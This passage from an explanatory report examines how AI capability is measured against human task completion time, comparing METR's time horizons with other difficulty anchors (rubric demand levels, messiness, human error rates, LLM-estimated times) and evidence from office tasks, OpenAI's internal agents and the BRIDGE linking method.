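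METR's chart is thus close to a chart of Rasch ability with human times labeling its vertical axis. Equal distances along that axis represent roughly equal gains in logits, even across the flat stretch. The uneven gains in the table apply to the corrected horizons. The labels on METR's chart are doubtful because a system with a published horizon of ten minutes may not have a 50% success rate on ten-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the conversion function is curved, the published numbers should not be called time horizons, though they remain useful as measures of ability.

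### Tasks longer than 30 hours

The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian used has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that point. The curve could flatten again or become steep. Their plot of difficulty against human time would show such a change once longer tasks were added, but checking the straight-line fit against its own predictions would not.

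The shape of this relationship strongly affects time horizon estimates for the strongest AI systems. Suppose a system's ability is one logit above the difficulty of a typical 30-hour task. If each further doubling of human time adds one logit of difficulty, the system's time horizon is 60 hours. If each doubling adds a quarter of a logit, the horizon is 480 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks. If each adds two logits, the horizon is about 42 hours. The system's results on the existing suite would be the same in all three cases.

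Even the long end of the measured curve is less certain than it looks, because most human times in that range are estimates and the longest are probably too high. If a task recorded as 16 hours really takes 8, it has the difficulty of an 8-hour task, so these errors make the curve look flatter at the long end than it is.

METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, more open-ended ones. If the longest tasks also tend to be the most open-ended, a steeper curve beyond 30 hours might reflect the kind of work instead of its length. Tasks that every AI system fails would not resolve this, since they show only that the curve is somewhere above the best system's ability. In one of METR's new tests, for example, AI systems had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

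## Anchors other than human time

Nguyen and Fithian estimate that human completion time accounts for only about half of the variance in task difficulty on METR's suite. Much of the rest seems to affect AI systems alike. Kwa and colleagues compared each system's success rate on each task with the rate predicted from human completion time, and found that the differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between systems. Other properties of the tasks must therefore make them easier or harder for AI systems in general, and some of these properties could replace or supplement human time as anchors.

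### Demand levels scored by rubric

Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated for its demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (the amount of work). A nineteenth number gives the chance of guessing wrong, for example 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

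Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and its rubric has a description and three example questions for every level. A puzzle about which categories overlap might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. GPT-4o rated all the questions. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

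Volume is based on human time. It is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs, as estimated by GPT-4o rather than measured. Zhou and colleagues included it because a question with ten simple additions is harder to get right than a question with one, though it takes no more skill at arithmetic. Atypicality addresses Witkin's concern about memorised solutions, which human time does not capture.

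An AI system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues find it by keeping only the questions where no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring, then fitting a logistic curve to the success rate at each level. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. Doing the same for all 18 scales gives the system's ability profile.

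Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but it would not change the model's success rate at each level or its ability score of 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues chose rubrics over item response models because they didn't want the scale to depend on a population of AI systems. Human populations are stable enough to base a scale on, but the set of AI systems changes every few months. They point to two studies, published a few months apart, that found different underlying abilities in language models. With rubrics, a question keeps its levels when new systems appear, and each system's abilities depend only on its own results. METR's time horizons also depend only on the results of the system being measured.

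The scales are less informative about the strongest systems. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few questions have demands above level 5, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolated from the curve. To keep the curve from flattening, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and gave it as much weight as all the real results combined. Scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that choice. They propose a second rubric to rate questions now at 5+ on levels from 5 to 10+.

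Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the 19 numbers predict whether an AI system will answer a given question correctly. For each of 15 systems, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text, one based on a language model trained further for this task and the other on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

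| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Specially trained language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand levels predict no better than the specially trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on new ones. The advantage on new tasks matters because an anchor is meant to place unfamiliar tasks on an existing scale. Predictions from demand levels still become much less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning systems, and the score for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them together.

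### Messiness with length held fixed

Kwa and colleagues tried a simpler set of covariates on METR's own tasks. They listed 16 yes-or-no properties that are common in real work and that they expected to make tasks harder for AI systems. These include a limited resource that the agent can't replace, an environment that changes by itself, an opponent that exploits mistakes, and no easy way to check the answer. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The average for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks is 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

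Each extra point of messiness lowers the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicts. If length alone predicts 50%, a task three points messier than average would have a success rate of about 26%. Messiness explains about a quarter of the variation that remains after accounting for length.

This effect can be converted into human time. A drop of 8 percentage points from 50% is about a third of a logit. Barry's shared slope implies 0.58 logits per doubling of human time, so one point of messiness is equivalent to making the task about one and a half times as long. The conversion is rough because the 8 points are an average over systems and tasks with very different success rates.

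Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and METR has very few that are both short and messy, so some of the apparent effect of length could come from messiness. The two contractors and one researcher who rated the tasks also had to use judgement. For one property, they had to decide whether a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task.

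Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties partly because AI systems at the time struggled with them. This probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and may make the score less useful for much older or newer systems.

They also deliberately made one task messier. The original task was to find a fact in a named report among many files. The new version replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and didn't name the report. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a change can more than double human time and still make a task easier for an AI.

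### Human error rates

The share of people who fail at a task is an older measure of difficulty than completion time, and schools already collect it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose turning it into a scale with this formula:

level = −log_B(share of the world's population who would succeed)

With a base B of 10, a tenth as many people can do a task at each successive level. A task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. This scale would meet Filan's objection that human time ignores how few people can do a task.

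ADeLe's levels follow the same idea as a rule of thumb, with a base of 10 on every scale. Romero and colleagues checked this against human answers from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources, and found bases of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. The base of about 1 means that questions rated as more demanding in comprehension were hardly any harder for people. Going up two levels in knowledge makes success about 26 times rarer, which is less than the effect of one level in volume. An AI system with an ability of 4 in both knowledge and volume is therefore not equally impressive on the two scales.

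These bases are uncertain because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues had language models adjust each test's success rates for differences in factors such as age and schooling. To check the adjustments, they gave the models one subgroup's success rate on a question, such as the younger participants' rate, and had them predict the rate for all participants.

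On the ICAR reasoning test, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The adjustment apparently made the order of difficulty worse on TIMSS, where the predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates.

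Error rates are also impractical to measure for hard tasks. If one person in 100,000 can do a task, finding ten who can would take about a million attempts, which isn't feasible when the task is an eight-hour programming project. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems' errors rise with human difficulty, but that evidence comes from simple tasks such as addition and anagrams.

### Can language models judge what people find hard?

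If language models could judge how many people would fail a question, researchers could estimate human error rates without testing people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested this on 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Millions of students take the exam each year, and the exam authority publishes question difficulties estimated from their answers with an item response model. Brant and colleagues converted these to a scale from 1 to 10 and had ten language models rate the same questions.

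The language models estimated difficulty poorly. The best rank correlation with the official difficulties was 0.37 over the whole exam and 0.45 within a single subject, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. All ten models underestimated the difficulty, most by about one point and o3 by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any of the models did. The ratings also varied a lot with the wording of the instructions. Across eight versions, GPT-4o's ratings of the same question typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

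More capable language models can be worse at judging difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models rate college admission test questions that were officially easy, medium or hard. At its best setting, which minimised randomness in its answers, GPT-4.1 recognised 43% of the hard questions as hard. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 recognised 5% and GPT-5 none, and each called 57% of the hard questions easy. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be a "curse of knowledge", where a capable solver can't see what weaker ones would struggle with. GPT-5's ratings got worse when it reasoned more before answering and better when it was told to think like a weak student.

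GPT-5 still put the questions in roughly the right order. With all three systems on default settings, its rank correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5. Its main error was shifting its ratings towards "easy", which a researcher could correct using questions of known difficulty. But an anchor has to keep the same zero point for years, and this one would need a new correction whenever the rater changed.

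ADeLe is partly protected from this problem because raters use its rubrics to judge a question's demands, not to guess how many people would fail. Its example questions also help fix the meaning of each level. However, GPT-4o was the rater that agreed well with people, and a different rater could place the same questions at different levels. Anyone who later adds questions using a new rater should first have it re-rate some of the old ones.

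### Covariates found automatically

Researchers chose ADeLe's scales and METR's messiness properties by hand, but Cui and colleagues had a language model look for covariates. They repeatedly showed it easy and hard questions, either in five easy-hard pairs or in a group with 20 of each, and had it propose reasons for the difference in difficulty. After they merged similar proposals, a second language model decided which questions each one applied to. A regression method then dropped the weak covariates.

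The method found plausible covariates for three benchmarks. Grade-school maths problems with several steps that build on earlier results were 1.5 logits harder than the rest. Logic puzzles that involve ordering at least five things were 1.4 logits harder than the other puzzles in their set. WinoGrande questions, which test everyday reasoning, were 0.9 logits harder if the answer depended on an unstated step in a chain of causes. These differences can't be added up like the weights in Fischer's linear logistic test model, because a maths problem with many steps may also be harder for other reasons.

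The covariates predicted the difficulty of new questions about as well as or better than language models that Cui and colleagues trained to predict it directly. Adding the covariates to those models improved their predictions. Of the three benchmarks, WinoGrande's question difficulty was the hardest to explain.

Such covariates are more useful for understanding a benchmark than for linking it to others. Putting five things in order, for example, is irrelevant to most maths problems, so that covariate can't be used to compare a benchmark of ordering tasks with a maths benchmark. The method also needs AI results from the start, so the covariates reflect what was hard for the tested systems. Difficulty is still measured in logits.

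### Human times guessed by language models

Estimated human times could offer the readable units of METR's scale without paying people to do the tasks. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, such as recognising shapes among scattered points. Its developer couldn't afford to time people, so he had four language models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. They made separate estimates for reaching scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. He gave them a detailed task description and, when available, example programs that had reached various scores.

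The four estimators sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten. Using all their estimates, the developer calculated time horizons that rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

The language models' estimates can't be checked against measured times, only against the developer's own guesses for three tasks, which he made before looking at the estimates. His guesses were lower by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and a factor of 8 for a score of 95%. Adjusting all the estimates to match his guesses lowered the time horizons by a similar factor and brought them close to METR's. He thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence.

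The adjustment also lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months, because it reduced the times for long tasks more than for short ones. Witkin suspects the same kind of error in METR's times. In this case, an error that grew from threefold to eightfold changed the doubling time by about a fifth, much less than it changed the horizons.

The developer also fitted GPT-5's curve separately for low and high scores, and the time horizon was shorter for high scores. The two horizons would be the same if human time determined difficulty. He suggests that some long tasks consist mostly of routine programming, which AI systems do well, while others that take people as long depend on a clever idea. Errors in the estimated human times could produce the same pattern, and it is hard to know which explanation is right without measured times.

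People's guesses can also be badly wrong, as Kwa and colleagues found when they timed people on SWE-bench Verified. A sensible compromise would be to time people on a sample of tasks from across the whole range and use the results to correct the guesses.

### How the anchors compare

| Anchor | Cost | Source of the values | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured human time | Very high for long tasks | Timed attempts | Seconds to many hours | Hours |
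| Rubric demand levels | Low once the rubrics exist | A language model's ratings | 0 to 5+, with few questions at the top | Levels of unequal size |
| Messiness | Low | Three people's ratings | 0 to 16, but no METR task above 8 | Points |
| Human error rate | Low if results exist, otherwise high | Test answers | Short questions that many people attempt | How rare success is |
| Automatically found covariates | Low if AI results exist | Language models and AI results | Mostly one benchmark at a time | Logits |
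| Guessed human time | Very low | Language models' guesses | No fixed limit | Hours, if the guesses are right |

The most objective anchors, measured times and error rates, are also the most expensive for hard tasks. At the HCAST rates, the human attempts for METR's first suite would cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. Even these anchors depend on who is tested. An exam question that most 17-year-olds fail may be easy for mathematics students, and maintainers fix their own code much faster than contractors do.

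Measured times and error rates stay the same when new AI systems appear, but ratings can change if a different language model makes them. The relationship between any of these anchors and AI difficulty can also change. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning systems were much better at logical and quantitative questions, while knowledge depended mostly on a system's size. A new training method can therefore make one kind of demand easier to meet and leave another unchanged, even if every question keeps its rating.

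### One readable unit or better predictions

With human time as the only covariate, a system's ability corresponds to a single length of task. Adding messiness improves the predictions, but the same ability then corresponds to different lengths. For an AI system with an ability of 4 logits, a weight of 0.58 logits per doubling and a third of a logit per point of messiness, the 50% horizon depends on messiness as follows:

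| Messiness | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 11 minutes |

A researcher can still report one number by choosing a standard messiness, such as the suite's average, and stating it with the horizon. This works if the weights are the same for all AI systems. If messiness affected some systems more than others, their ranking could depend on which standard the researcher chose.

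A single number makes less sense when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. In the formula with messiness, a shorter task can always compensate for a messier one. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, give the example of a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second demand is well above the system's ability, and its spare ability in the third area doesn't help. Averaging the system's abilities into one score would hide that weakness.

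Using many covariates also requires many tasks. ADeLe has over 16,000 questions for estimating how its demands combine. METR has 228 tasks in 79 families, and tasks in a family tend to share properties. With 18 covariates, that would leave about four families per weight, so a few unusual families could change the weights considerably. For a suite of that size, it is more realistic to use human time and one or two well-chosen additions, such as messiness.

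## Human time as an anchor outside benchmark software tasks

Human time can serve as a general anchor only if it also predicts difficulty outside METR's software tasks. In another kind of work, time horizons might all be shorter by a constant factor, but researchers could still measure how fast they grow. Or longer tasks might be barely harder than shorter ones, in which case a time horizon would mean very little. Researchers have found examples of both.

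### Nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. Most of the human times came from rougher sources than paid baseliners, and some came from Thomas Kwa himself. These are some of the sources:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest maths problems | Kwa timed himself on 28 problems |
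| Mock AIME | A maths contest with 15 questions | The three-hour limit, assuming the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Kwa's times from practising for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | The length of human demonstrations |
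| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between takeovers by the driver, at assumed speeds |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | The length of the video |

People succeed at 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the human completion times for those tasks by 0.72 to account for failures. The result is the total time people would spend if they tried a task one after another until someone succeeded. METR did not apply this correction to its own suite.

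Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a time horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of human time, the average on its own suite. The assumed slope greatly affects the estimated time horizon when a score is far from 50%. Suppose an AI system gets 80% on a benchmark whose tasks all take people ten minutes. Its time horizon is 50 minutes if the slope is 0.6, about four hours if it is 0.3, and 22 minutes if it is 1.2.

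The best AI systems had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest maths and science questions, with METR's own suite in the middle of the group. Computer use was the outlier, with far shorter horizons that were roughly two years behind the others. But these horizons were growing about as fast, so they seem to be shorter by a constant factor. The median doubling time across the benchmarks was about 4 months. The fastest was about 2.5 months, and the slowest, for Tesla's driving software, was 17 to 20 months.

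METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy. All the benchmarks except the driving data consist of tasks that require few resources to run and score, which makes them easier for companies to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from them. The study is decent evidence that horizons are also growing fast outside METR's suite, but weak evidence about how long they are in most jobs.

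### Contest problems and long videos

Some benchmarks publish scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks by difficulty, so METR could measure how steeply the odds of failure rise with human completion time instead of assuming a slope. METR dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems had slopes below 0.25 logits per doubling of that time. At 0.25, doubling the time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.8 at METR's usual slope of 0.6.

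Programming contest problems easily pass this test. For the steep slope on LiveCodeBench to match the slope on METR's suite, hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones, but by Kwa's times they take only five times as long. METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than length. Human time predicts failure well here, but partly because it correlates with something else, such as the need for a clever idea.

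Video length only weakly predicts how hard a video question is for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model answered 82% of Video-MME's questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, each doubling of length adds only about 0.14 logits of difficulty. By METR's extrapolation, the model would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

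Video length is a poor measure of human time because people can skip through a video. METR therefore used CG-Bench, whose annotations show how much of each video a viewer needs to see. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions and found that success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question, since someone still has to find and combine the same few moments.

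On GPQA Diamond, human time seems strongly related to difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo, which did poorly, but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well. METR suggests checking whether faulty reference answers explain the weak relation. A strong system gets most questions right, so its remaining failures could be mostly on questions with wrong reference answers, regardless of how long those questions take people.

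METR also tested price as a substitute for human time, using SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that lists what the client paid for each one. The success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price, even though the jobs resemble the software tasks in METR's suite. A "task value horizon" in dollars would therefore be meaningless, at least on this benchmark.

### Tasks from ordinary jobs

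In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of human time as an anchor outside software. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to keep only tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which excludes purely physical work. This gave them 12,078 specific assignments based on 6,648 O\*NET tasks, most of which take people between one and ten hours.

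Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment. People with experience of the work estimated how long it takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. Answers rated 7 or higher are usable without edits. A 7 means barely sufficient work, an 8 means average work, and a 9 means work better than an average employee's. The models scored 7 or higher in 60% of cases, 8 or higher in 50%, and 9 in 27%.

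Longer assignments were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 logits per doubling. At that rate, an AI system that succeeds at 60% of one-hour assignments should succeed at 53% of ten-hour ones. With METR's usual slope, the figure would be 17%.

Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's 2025 data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times the slope for their own office tasks. That is about half of METR's usual slope, probably because a single curve fitted to strong and weak AI systems together is flatter than curves fitted to each system separately. Fitting each language model separately did not make the slopes for the office tasks much steeper, so the real gap may be larger than fourfold.

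The slope was clearly different from zero in only half of the 22 occupational groups. It was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.39 per tenfold increase in human time. For computing and mathematical jobs it was 0.29, close to the overall figure. Human time therefore hardly predicted difficulty for computing work either, which counts against the idea that it works for software and fails elsewhere.

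Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which AI systems almost never fail, but leaving out the shortest tasks only lowered the METR slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve by mixing up long and short tasks, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Barry thought 80% of METR's own estimates were within a factor of four, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two, so errors in the times probably explain at most part of the gap.

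Rating errors could add to the flattening, although Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise matters much. If raters got a fifth of their verdicts wrong at random, true success rates of 90% and 10% would appear as 74% and 26%, and the gap between them in logits would shrink by about half.

Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks probably matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right result, whereas many office tasks can be done acceptably in different ways. The form of the test may matter just as much. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the AI system had to reply in at most 700 words, without opening files or asking questions. An assignment that takes a person two days became a single page of text, so much of what makes long work hard, such as keeping track of earlier decisions and recovering from mistakes, could not cause a failure. Mertens and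 colleagues point out that the word limit could also have hurt long assignments most and made the slope steeper, but 84% of answers were under 600 words.

### Fast doubling on a flat curve

A flat slope makes time horizons almost useless as a summary. At 0.27 logits per tenfold increase in human time, the 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's suite. The same AI system's horizon could be minutes or years, depending on which success rate is used.

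The doubling time also becomes misleading. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best language models went from 60% to about 70% success on 90-minute assignments, a gain of 0.44 logits in 15 months. With a slope of 0.08 logits per doubling of task length, that gain amounts to more than five doublings, and Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same gain would be about three quarters of a doubling, for a doubling time of 20 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success rates change, and estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

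### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can see whether agents succeed at work that somebody needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human time, used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

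OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November, with a stricter measure that counts only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second band is one doubling of human time above the first. The drop between them is 0.69 logits in March and 0.46 in October, compared with METR's 0.6. Two bands are very little evidence, but they suggest that human time predicts difficulty about as well in this work as on METR's suite, in sharp contrast to the office assignments. A straight line through the October figures gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March.

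Some of that change may not come from better agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit agents.

The kind of work also matters. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If the two kinds of task took people equally long, the difference would be 2.4 logits, which is the effect of making a task about 16 times longer at METR's slope. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the other 75% of the coding tasks failures, but they include any that an agent finished with some help.

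Estimating how long finished work would take a human is becoming easier. The research organisation Epoch AI had three AI systems estimate how long an experienced engineer, without AI tools, would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex software. Because all of these changes had been good enough to merge, the collection shows how much work people and agents completed but not how often agents failed, which is also needed to calculate a time horizon.

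### Naam's comparison with METR

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI systems can do in real work. Naam compared the companies' 80% time horizons with METR horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same AI systems, the projected METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which came from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

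The ratios are even larger for the best AI system of 1 September 2026. Naam projects a METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The two OpenAI bands for October give a similar horizon of about 16 minutes, if the straight line through them also holds for much shorter tasks.

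Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved, which is consistent with limited autonomy.

Besides realism, the two kinds of horizon differ in how they treat human intervention. OpenAI's November measure counts a task against the agent if a researcher had to step in even once. This includes stepping in to clarify a vague request, when the agent may have done nothing wrong. On METR's suite, nobody steps in, and the instructions are written to make intervention unnecessary.

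The human times may also describe different people. METR's are for a newcomer to the project, whereas the companies' estimates may be for their own researchers, who know the code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours, which would remove a large part of a 33-fold gap.

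Tasks that nobody could complete are another problem, and Naam lists them among the objections he received. Benchmark developers try to remove impossible tasks, but researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At METR's slope, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth. If 20% or more are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon shrinks much less, so it would be the better one to compare.

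Finally, the METR figures in Naam's ratios are projections, so any error in converting the index into hours carries over into the ratios. Naam is still right that a METR horizon of a day doesn't mean agents can be trusted with a day of a researcher's work. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Naam is also right that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, as Kwa concedes. But a ratio of 33 also reflects differences in how success is defined, who supplied the human times and which tasks were chosen, and nobody has yet separated these four effects.

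### When long work is easy

A longer task is harder mainly when it has more steps that all have to go right. Suppose an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. It would complete 93% of tasks with 7 steps, 50% of those with 70, and 0.1% of those with 700. If human time is proportional to the number of steps, then human time predicts difficulty very well.

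Repetitive work is different if some mistakes are acceptable. If the 700 steps are labelling 700 separate documents, and the customer accepts up to 5% wrong labels, the same system will almost always succeed. It would be slightly less likely to succeed with 70 documents, because a few unlucky errors make up a larger share. Going from 70 documents to 700 therefore increases human time tenfold, while the difficulty stays about the same or falls.

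Reading and watching also take people a long time without adding many steps. According to Epoch AI, AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. People spend much of their time on such a task reading, which AI systems do much faster. Watching a training run for hours may be similar, which could partly explain why OpenAI's agents do so well at it.

### When short work is hard

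Some tasks, like the five-minute issues that METR's maintainers resolved in their own code, are quick for people because of what they already know. An agent usually doesn't get that knowledge from its instructions. Mertens and colleagues largely removed this problem by putting all the necessary information in the prompt, so their success rates may be much higher than a company would get by giving agents the same work with the usual brief instructions.

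Other tasks are quick because they rely on skills that nearly everyone has. According to Epoch AI, people take a median of 112 seconds on OSWorld's computer tasks and succeed at about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded at a little over 40%. The benchmark's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often when the agent had the right plan but missed the button. Poor clicking can't fully explain the agents' difficulty, since METR found similarly short time horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

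A handicap like poor clicking may also disappear quickly once developers fix the cause, and horizons could then jump without any broader gain in ability. At the other extreme, METR cites an observation that chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years, because a person would need that long to find equally good moves. Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, although people regard all three as games of skill that take an evening to play.

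## Attaching human time to a scale built from shared AI systems

Some researchers combine overlap linking with human time to get familiar units without timing people on every task. They first estimate abilities and difficulties from AI results, then use a limited set of human times to convert the scale into hours.

Researchers can attach hours to the task difficulties if they know how long people take on some of the tasks, or to the AI systems' abilities if they know METR's time horizons for some of the systems.

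### How BRIDGE predicts human times

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, attached hours to task difficulties. They started with a table of successes and failures on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Counts as a success | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first suite | 170 | Success in at least half of the runs | METR's, used to set the units |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | The code passes the tests | Annotators' time bands |
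| Cybench | Security puzzles that at least one AI system solved | Finding a hidden string | Time until the first human solve |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine learning contests, each counted as three tasks | A valid entry, an above-median entry or a medal | None |
| GDPval | Assignments from 44 occupations | At least 4 out of 5 from an AI judge | None |

They then fitted an item response model with a separate slope for each task:

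logit(p) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The steeper a task's slope, the more sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones, and a task with a slope of zero provides no information about ability. The table had results for 51% of the possible system-task pairs, and the fit used only those results.

Liu and colleagues then took only METR's tasks, plotted the logarithm of each task's human time against its estimated difficulty, and fitted a straight line. The line accounts for 81% of the variance in log human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. If a difficulty of 0 corresponded to 10 minutes, a difficulty of 2 would correspond to 51 minutes and a difficulty of 3 to almost two hours.

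The same line predicts a human completion time for any task with an estimated difficulty. For most SWE-bench Verified tasks, the predicted time is between one minute and one hour. On MLE-bench, predicted times for winning a medal are mostly between 4 and 64 hours, while those for submitting a valid entry can be less than a minute.

The line also converts each AI system's ability into a time horizon. Liu and colleagues took the best system from each two-month period and found that the horizon doubled about every 6 months, reaching roughly two hours for the best system of late 2025. That system's 80% horizon was about 40 minutes.

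### How large the errors are

Two of the benchmarks have human times that the fit did not use. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times rose from one of the annotators' time bands to the next and matched the bands better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. This is weaker support than it seems, because the annotators assumed an engineer who knew the code, whereas BRIDGE's time scale comes from METR's timings of newcomers. Accurate predictions should therefore often be longer than the annotators' bands.

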